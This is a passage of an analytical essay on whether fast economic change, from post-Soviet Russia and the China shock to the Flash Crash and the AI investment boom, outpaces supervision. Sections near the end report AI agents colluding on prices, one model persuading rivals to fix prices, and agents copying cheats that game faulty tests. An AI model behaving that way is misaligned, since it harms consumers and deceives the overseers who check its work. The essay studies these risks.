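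Some economists also question how large the collapse was. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Brighter View of Russia* summarises the case made by Anders Åslund, another former adviser to the Russian government. Official output fell by 44% between 1989 and 1998, but Soviet managers had exaggerated production to meet their targets, and some of what they produced was useless. *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* gives the example of Soviet canneries that made good fresh fish inedible, which the statistics counted as value added. Closing such a cannery lowers measured output but makes people better off. Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued in *A Normal Country* (2005) that Russia's corruption, inequality and economic instability were typical of middle-income countries such as Mexico and Argentina. *Comparing Apples* replied that Russia should be compared with other formerly communist countries,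 and that it did worse than they did.

Åslund is probably right that the official figure overstates the loss, but bad statistics cannot explain the unpaid wages or the early deaths. Other countries' experience also counts against blaming speed alone. Poland freed most of its prices on 1 January 1990, earlier than Russia. Its output fell by about 18% over two years and passed its 1989 level in 1996. Several economies that were reformed very slowly also recovered. Popov noted that by 2004–05 Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan were among the countries producing more than in 1989. Their rulers were mostly authoritarian, and some of the output figures are suspect, but their state institutions had kept working.

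Loss of control could also cause rapid reform, since a government that can no longer enforce price controls may have little choice but to abolish them quickly. Russia was close to this position in January 1992, and copying China's slower method would have required a plan that factories still obeyed. The state's weakness is less of an excuse for the loans-for-shares auctions. It did not force the government to let bidders run them, and a delay of a year or two would have cost little compared with the value of the companies.

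### Why a small national change overwhelmed some American towns

Imports from China rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, an average of a quarter of a percentage point a year. Economists had expected the effects to be spread thinly, because workers who lost jobs in furniture factories could move to other industries or towns.

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied competition from Chinese imports by dividing the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people typically both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to this competition from the industries it had at the start. For example, a town that made furniture faced far more Chinese competition than a town with as many factory workers making cement. Imports could also have risen because Americans wanted more of a product, so they used China's sales of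 the same goods to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from changes in China.

In "The China Syndrome" (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Imports rose by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.1 points. The actual fall was 2 points, so imports would explain 55% of it. But only about half of the variation in imports came from changes in Chinese supply. Counting just that half, they attributed to China 26% of the decline after 2000 and the loss of about 1.5 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2007.

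Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* that competition from China eliminated 2 to 2.4 million U.S. jobs between 1999 and 2011, or about 200,000 a year. Their estimate also included losses among suppliers and other local businesses. A critical article in National Review compared these losses with the five million workers who leave their employers in a typical month. By that standard the loss is tiny, about one in every 300 departures.

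People in a factory town cannot take most of the jobs that open up elsewhere in the country. In North Hickory, North Carolina, 43% of working-age people worked in manufacturing in 2000, and fewer than one in six had a degree. When furniture factories closed, shops and builders lost customers just as thousands of people were looking for work. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the damage was still visible in 2019, although growth in Chinese imports had levelled off around 2010. About 86% of the decline in manufacturing employment showed up as a decline in total employment. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39.

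Places with many graduates did better. Raleigh-Cary, also in North Carolina, faced almost as large an increase in Chinese competition as North Hickory, but 34% of its working-age residents had degrees and only 17% worked in manufacturing. In such places, greater exposure to imports was eventually associated with a higher employment rate, partly because people left.

Government help hardly reached the people it was meant for. In their original study, Autor and colleagues found that disability payments per person in affected areas rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. Most people who go on disability benefit stay on it until they retire or die, so the system supported many workers by helping them leave work for good. National unemployment was only 4.6% in 2007. The central bank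 sets one interest rate for the whole country, and policymakers who looked at national figures had little reason to act. The government therefore kept control of the national economy while large parts of the country got no effective correction.

### Recovery of places and recovery of people

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used confidential census records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the affected areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in manufacturing, but on average the original factory workers did not recover. They were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move to another area. The new jobs went disproportionately to women, graduates, minorities and immigrants, often in restaurants, shops, schools and clinics.

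This is compatible with the 2021 finding that employment had not recovered, because the two studies measure employment differently. The number of jobs can return to its old level while the share of residents with a job keeps falling, if more people arrive and fewer leave, as happened in these areas. "Labor markets adjust over the course of generations," Autor told the New York Times, as quoted in MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?*

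Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about jobs in *The China Shock Revisited*, finding that new service jobs offset the lost factory jobs on average, even between 1997 and 2007. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from plants that stayed open but switched to activities such as research, management or wholesale. Their results differ from those of earlier studies because they classified industries differently, measured import competition relative to the size of each market and began in 1997 rather than 2000. They write that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong, so the national effect on employment remains uncertain. The studies disagree less about the places that suffered most, since Bloom and colleagues also found that few jobs moved into services in areas with many factories and few graduates.

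Other critics object to treating these studies as any kind of national count. AEI's *You Autor Know* stresses that they mainly compare some areas with others. A 2-point difference could mean that exposed towns lost 2% of their jobs while the rest of the country stayed the same, or that exposed towns lost 1% while the rest gained 1%. In the second case, the country may have lost no jobs overall. This is a fair criticism of the headline job totals, and Autor and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2021. They also accepted that the country as a whole gained slightly, for example through lower prices. The criticism does not affect the finding that people in exposed towns did much worse than people elsewhere.

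The effects of AI may be spread differently from those of Chinese import competition. Autor told Fortune in May 2026 that American firms experienced Chinese competition as "a pure negative competitive shock", whereas many will experience AI as higher productivity, even if it displaces workers. Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* notes that most American workers had no exposure to Chinese imports, and argues that the differences between the two should make people less worried about AI. That is plausible if job losses from AI are as large but more spread out, because people who lose their jobs would live in places where others are still earning and hiring. But if AI affected many occupations everywhere at once, workers would have fewer unaffected industries and towns to move to.

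### Institutions and speed

China's experience shows that a government can keep policy control while its economy doubles every seven years. The Chinese government had banks it could direct, local officials who carried out its orders, and a plan it could still enforce while markets grew. Russia lacked much of this, and it privatised valuable companies before it could police their owners. The American government was strong and its economy grew slowly, but it had no effective way to respond to a local economic collapse. Speed still mattered in all three countries. If Chinese imports had taken forty years to reach their 2007 level, many of the older workers in North Hickory would have retired before their factories closed.

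None of these economies grew nearly as fast as the fastest growth that AI researchers discuss, and all of them still needed human labour. Chinese factories needed tens of millions of migrants, whose wages rose quickly when the supply of young rural workers tightened in the 2000s.

China and South Korea were also catching up with richer countries. Their firms could buy machines already in use elsewhere, which is a major reason the two countries grew so fast. Their governments could borrow rules in the same way. When China introduced national emission limits for new cars around 2000, it based them on limits Europe had adopted about eight years earlier, after European regulators had done the testing and argued with the manufacturers. A government facing a technology that is new everywhere would have to do that work itself, at the same time as every other government.

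## Have markets already moved too fast for people to supervise?

The governments of China, Russia and the United States had years to respond, even if they used them badly. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators needed months to work out why. It is the best-documented loss of supervision in any market.

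### Four and a half minutes in May

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff of the two agencies traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the shares of 500 large American companies.

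Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Then a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to keep sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size that took price and time into account had lasted more than five hours.

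| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the E-mini falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
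| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| about 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the fund's first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon sold them, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) identifies this loop as central to the crash. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the program aims to sell 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

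Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were not trading for quick resale sold over 80,000 futures contracts and bought about 50,000. The firms that buy from sellers and resell to buyers could not absorb the difference of 30,000. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that these firms together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

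The size of the fund's sale does not explain the crash by itself. Its program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the exchange paused trading. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after the pause, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The market had lacked buyers at 2:45, when waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it, and found that these traders behaved during the fall much as they had on the three days before. They kept their holdings small and often took the last orders at the old price just before it moved. The slower market makers did change their behaviour. A firm that watched its fast-trading program for unusual behaviour that afternoon might therefore have seen none, even as the market fell.

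Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. When these programs all stopped at about 2:45, some individual shares had no serious buyers left. Market makers had to keep some offer open at all times, and did so with "stub quotes", prices so extreme that nobody expected to trade at them. Customers' orders to sell at any price now went through at one cent, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening.

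Explaining the crash took much longer. The agencies published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after twelve days and the full account, which was still incomplete, after nearly five months. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that day that he never meant to carry out. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

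### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled roughly a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes when its software failed. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure in unusual detail.

Knight had written new code for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed it on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that code on. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that stopped the old code from sending orders once a customer's order was filled, and had never retested the code. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out orders to fill them. From 212 customer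 orders, Knight made 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

People at Knight had more time to react than anyone had in the Flash Crash. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. While orders kept flowing, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

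Supervision can fail even when people are watching. Knight's staff could have disconnected the system within seconds if they had known what was wrong, or if they had had a rule to disconnect first and investigate later. Investors rescued the firm, which merged with a competitor and paid a $12 million penalty, according to Finextra.

### How sensible rules produce absurd prices

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other program then set its price at 1.27059 times the first. Each rule made some sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, while the second probably did not own the book and needed a margin to buy it from the first. Together the rules raised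 both prices by about 27% a day, to a peak of $23.7 million before somebody stepped in.

In Hayek's example of tin, a higher price makes people use less, which eases the shortage. Neither bookseller's program considered whether people were buying, so higher prices only led to higher prices. In the Flash Crash, falling prices drove buyers away and triggered some customers' standing instructions to sell if a share fell to a set price, which pushed prices down further.

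Feedback is more dangerous when many traders follow similar rules. In August 2007, several investment funds that relied on statistical models lost heavily within three days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds and pushed them to sell too. The firms could not see how similar their strategies were until they lost money together. If thousands of companies let the same few AI models trade for them, they could have this problem without choosing similar strategies.

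People can no longer supervise such a loop when it runs faster than they can react. The book's price rose once a day, so a person could have stopped it at any point over several weeks. The E-mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, barely enough time for a trader to check that the price on the screen was genuine.

### What a pause can do

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or limits trading after a large price move. The one that ended the E-mini's fall worked without any human decision. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. Five seconds was long enough for programs to respond, and perhaps for a few people who were already prepared to trade.

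This pause applied to everyone at once, whereas each trading firm that paused on its own left fewer buyers for those who stayed. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but those shares traded on many other markets. It slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, and less than two minutes later Accenture shares sold for one cent on another market, while E-mini prices were already rising. These times come from CME Group, which had an interest in showing that its market was not to blame, but they fit the regulators' account.

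American exchanges therefore adopted common price limits from 2013. If a share's price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, the rule caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Because trading in some shares had stopped, traders could not work out the value of funds that held them, and shares in several funds sold for far less than the funds' holdings were worth.

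Circuit breakers can also cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Investors hurried to sell before prices hit the second limit, and on the fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

A trading pause works only if someone can impose it on all the important trading venues. That was hard enough for American shares, which had a national regulator and few exchanges. Over about a day in October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, and no authority could have paused trading on all of those exchanges. Online shops, freelance work and negotiations between companies' software would be even harder to pause centrally.

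### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software can also harm customers gradually by keeping prices high. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 100 a day at a high price and would each earn 60 at a competitive one. A station that undercuts its rival earns 140 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes a day to notice and then charges the low price for five days, the first station gains 40 and then loses 200. If the rival has software that responds within an hour, the gain shrinks to less than 2. Fast responses can therefore remove the reason to cut prices, even though they look like fierce competition.

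Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can learn to collude by themselves. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, trying different prices at random and gradually favouring those that had earned good profits. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. On average, they earned profits about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This shows that the programs had learned to punish price cuts as well as to charge high prices.

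In the study, these programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to learn. At one price change a minute, that would take more than a year and a half, and real costs and customers would change in the meantime. Firms could train programs in simulations first, but this would work only if the simulations resembled their markets.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which gained access to pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted their prices. In their 2020 working paper, stations that apparently adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but those without nearby competitors did not. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both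 had adopted it and not at all if only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that had to learn. Having to infer adoption is a weakness of the study, though it is hard to see why mistakes about who used the software would produce this pattern.

Language models remove some of the practical obstacles to collusion between pricing programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that older programs needed long training and competitors could exploit them, whereas a language model can follow written instructions in many markets. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market and found that it quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Its instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026)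 cites experiments in which language models running rival firms divided up the products between them, again without communicating directly.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. These differences could make high prices harder to sustain. How much protection they offer probably depends on how many AI companies end up supplying the market.

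American competition law punishes agreements between competitors, but a high price alone is not illegal. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed with the Justice Department in November 2025 to stop using competitors' recent private data in its recommendations. New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through such software that autumn, and California passed a wider law against using shared pricing software to restrain trade. These measures deal with competitors who use a common supplier or pool their information. They are poorly suited to two shops whose separate programs have each learned that cutting prices is unprofitable, because the shops have made no agreement and perhaps nobody knows this is happening.

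### Markets where both sides are software

AI agents can also shop for people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which each customer had an AI agent that searched for restaurants, asked them questions and paid for a meal. Other agents represented the restaurants. A meal was valued at twice its average price if it met all the customer's requirements, and at nothing if it missed one. If the average price was $20, an agent that paid $18 earned its customer a benefit of $22 for the right meal and lost them $18 for the wrong one.

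When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result. But in the market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, showing agents 100 search results rather than three reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. They also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one.

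All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well choose better. The preference for quick offers still matters, because it would put businesses that supervise their agents at a disadvantage. A restaurant whose owner wanted to approve each offer would lose customers to one that let its agent answer immediately.

More capable agents do not necessarily behave better. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated vending-machine businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded rival agents to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it seemed to have identified the business as simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop. In this case, at least, the agents wrote their agreement down, so an investigator could have found it.

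AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. They could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which their instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

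An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw these cheats in the team's records still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

The study concerns programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it does not show that a dishonest sales trick would spread through a market the same way. The spread of cheating also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the difference in cheating disappeared. Restarting agents might therefore work somewhat like a circuit breaker, if the new ones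 could not read the old records.

### A market with a wall around it

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mainly at Google DeepMind, propose in *Virtual Agent Economies* to keep some of this trade separate from the human economy. They sort markets for AI agents by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily trouble can pass between them and the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate action, a vast agent economy will emerge that is wide open to the human one. A crash among agents could then spread to ordinary businesses, as the E-mini's fall spread to shares.

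Their alternative is partial separation. Agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only at certain points and under some human oversight. If two people's agents wanted the same hotel room, for example, one could give way in return for agent currency from the other, then spend it later on something its owner cares about more. If prices in the agent market became erratic, supervisors could close the exchange points while they investigated. Many online markets now have no comparable place where a pause can take effect.

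Tomašev and colleagues accept that complete separation would make the market useless, because agents have to book real hotel rooms. That also limits how much protection separation gives. If most hotel rooms were sold through agents, a breakdown in the agent market would leave people without rooms, whatever currency the agents used. No single company can decide how separate the agent economy is, and companies would probably find it more convenient to connect their agents directly to ordinary money. A government could require separation in a risky sector, such as electricity trading, much more easily than across the whole economy.

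The proposal also has to deal with inequality between agents, which a wall would not reduce. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They suggest that agents may negotiate at speeds comparable to high-frequency trading, in which case small advantages could add up over huge numbers of deals.

### Why these failures ended, and when one might not

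The essay *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep the Future Human, warns of AI-driven markets that run "far beyond human comprehension or control". One reply is that markets have moved too fast for people to supervise before, with little lasting harm. On the day of the Flash Crash, 6 May 2010, the main share indices closed about 3% down, and investors had their worst trades cancelled. Regulators introduced trading pauses for individual large shares within five weeks and banned stub quotes before the end of the year. Knight's losses fell mostly on its owners. In March 2020, when prices fell sharply because of the pandemic, market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days, and trading resumed each time.

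That good record counts against the idea that speed alone makes a market uncontrollable. But the repairs mostly addressed the most recent failure. When Knight's software malfunctioned, a rule requiring brokers to prevent such errors had been in force for about a year. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data, and according to the SEC it responded only with changes to prevent a repeat of that error. Unexpected price swings also continued. On 15 October 2014 the price of US government debt, one of the most heavily traded assets in the world, rose sharply and fell back within about twelve minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues wondered whether such events had become normal.

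The Flash Crash was brief partly because people knew roughly what shares were worth. Nothing had happened to Accenture's business between 2:40 and 2:48, so buyers who saw a price of one cent could be confident it was wrong. A market for new services that agents sell mainly to each other might have no earlier price to return to and few people able to judge a new one. IMD, a Swiss business school, makes the related argument that as financial firms use more AI, the financial system becomes more complex for the authorities who supervise it.

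Cancelling trades was also easy because shares are entries in a computer. If faulty agents had ordered steel, closed a warehouse or shut down a power station, a regulator could not have undone it that evening. Buyers in 2010 could return because they had their own money. Traders who had borrowed heavily might have had to keep selling, which could have put their lenders in trouble next. Knight could disconnect its program because people knew how to run the firm without it, which may not be true of a company that has handed most of its decisions to AI.

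The failures that last longest may be those that look normal. A share price of one cent attracts attention within seconds. But if pricing programs at two petrol stations keep margins 28% higher than they would otherwise be, drivers still see two similar prices on opposite sides of the road, as they always have.

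## Could the AI investment boom end in a financial crisis?

A technology can work well and still ruin many of its investors. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compares the AI boom with earlier booms in canals, railways, electrification and the internet. Each time, a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could earn back, investment collapsed, and a recession followed.

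Companies have to build before customers pay, so they rely on forecasts of demand. Competition can lead them to invest too much even if the forecasts are right. Suppose five companies each spend 100 trying to win a market that will be worth 300. Each hopes to win, but together they spend 500 and lose 200.

A bad investment does not cause a crisis by itself. If a company spends 100 of its own money on a data centre that turns out to be worth 70, it loses 30 and little else happens. If it borrowed 80 of the 100, it loses its own 20 and its lender loses 10. The lender may then sell the building in a hurry for 55. Someone who lent 60 against a similar building now has too little security and may want to sell too. Borrowing and forced sales thus spread losses to people who had nothing to do with the first data centre.

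### Three booms and what they left behind

In the mid-1840s, British investors could buy a railway share with a small deposit, often a tenth of its price, and the company demanded the rest as it built the line. Parliament authorised around 9,000 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847, but companies never built about a third of it. Andrew Odlyzko argued in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have worked out from reliable figures that traffic would be too low to produce the profits they expected. When companies demanded the rest of the money, many shareholders had to sell other shares to pay it.

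The American telecoms boom of the late 1990s also rested on a bad forecast. Industry executives said internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko found it was roughly doubling each year, which is very fast but far from enough to fill the cables. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers the money to buy their products, so they lost both sales and loans when those customers failed.

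The boom that ended in 2008 was in American housing. Lenders gave mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising, and banks packaged the loans into securities that they sold around the world.

| | British railways | US telecoms and internet | US housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 7% of national output in 1847 | Over $500 billion in five years | Mortgage debt rose from $5.3 trillion to $10.5 trillion, 2001–07 |
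| Price fall | Railway shares: about two thirds by 1850 | Nasdaq share index: 78% by 2002 | House prices: about 27% by 2012 |
| Wider damage | Contributed to a banking panic in 1847 | Output fell by less than 1%; unemployment peaked at 6.3% | Output fell by about 4%; unemployment peaked at 10% |
| Lasting assets | About 4,000 more miles of line by 1850 | Fibre networks, mostly unused for years | Houses, many in places with too few buyers |

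An AI bust would probably leave less infrastructure behind than the railway mania did. Data-centre buildings and power connections may last for decades, but the chips could be out of date within a few years.

### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2000

In 2010, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that the fall in dot-com shares had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth. That was at least as much as the housing bust destroyed, yet only a mild recession followed. The size of the loss therefore cannot explain why the housing bust led to a worse downturn.

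Who bore the loss mattered more. Most people who owned internet shares had bought them with their own money. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that before the 2008 crisis, the five largest investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of those assets could wipe them out. The banks also relied on very short loans. Bear Stearns borrowed up to $70 billion overnight, and its lenders could refuse to renew the loans the next morning. Homeowners had also borrowed heavily. A family that had put down 10% lost its entire stake when the price of its house fell by 10%, and Atif Mian and Amir Sufi showed in *House of Debt* (2014) that indebted households cut their spending most.

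Derivatives spread these losses from one firm to another. In a credit default swap, a derivative that works much like insurance, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a borrower defaults. Traders could buy one without owning the loan, so the bets on a mortgage could add up to more than the mortgage itself. The insurance company AIG had sold this protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities without setting aside enough money to honour it. When buyers demanded cash, the government rescued AIG because its failure would have passed losses on to banks that thought they were insured.

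In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether privately negotiated derivatives needed new rules. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts. By mid-2008 their face value had grown from $95 trillion to $673 trillion, about 30% a year. (Face value greatly overstates potential losses, but the contracts' market value grew almost as fast.) Congress reversed course in 2010, and the main rule on routing trades through central clearing houses took effect from 2013. The market had grown at the rate some people expect of an AI economy, and supervision arrived 15 years after Born raised the issue. But speed was only part of the problem, because Congress had deliberately exempted derivatives.

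### Who is paying for AI?

The BIS expects the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that build the biggest data centres, to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. In *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's latest stability report, 樊 (2026) writes that AI investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

Until 2026, strong cash flows reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Several of them now spend more than they take in. Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026) reported that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in.

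The hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, according to *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. This suggests that borrowing has paid for roughly a third of the more than $1 trillion of spending, though the two figures may not cover the same companies. The hyperscalers' annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation rose by $323 billion over the same period, so the largest borrowers look far safer than the telecoms companies of 2000.

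Borrowing across the whole industry has grown faster. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance. The share depends heavily on which companies are counted. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives a Bank of England estimate of about 8% for hyperscalers alone.

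The Federal Reserve also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt, including leases on buildings not yet in use, long-term purchase contracts and guarantees. This total is an upper limit on losses, far above any likely loss. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from seven companies' filings and found that it was mostly their own leases and orders, with guarantees for other companies making up about 4%. But a company owes rent on a data centre even if nobody wants the computing power, so its costs could not fall as fast as its revenue.

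Suppliers and customers also invest in each other. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If outside customers never come, the chip maker loses both its investment and a buyer. The BIS finds that such circular financing is widespread, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the resulting links make stress more likely to spread.

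Shortages give companies another reason to commit early. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available memory-chip capacity. IDC also expected smartphones to cost about 29% more that year. A company that fears running out may sign a contract for several years. The BIS warns that such contracts could encourage overinvestment and increase losses if demand falls short of expectations.

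### If AI disappoints

The BIS describes how disappointing profits could turn into a wider bust. In this scenario, share prices fall, and households, which own more shares than they used to, spend less. Hyperscalers cancel projects, and their weaker suppliers and building contractors cannot repay their loans. Lenders then become wary of companies in general, which could cause "a corporate credit freeze" that stops investment well outside the AI industry.

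Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, could spread the damage from an AI bust. Many small and medium-sized firms borrow from them, and some funds have already sold assets because investors wanted their money back. Banks also lend to the funds. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit and utilities, though much of that is to borrowers that would probably survive a bust.

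The BIS acknowledges that shares and corporate bonds rarely crash together, with 2008 and March 2020 as exceptions. American banks also report capital close to historical highs, so the present figures suggest a crash more like that of 2000 than 2008. This conclusion is doubtful mainly because nobody knows exactly who holds the risk. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that this uncertainty makes investors sell more when the mood changes. In a Federal Reserve survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

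### If AI succeeds

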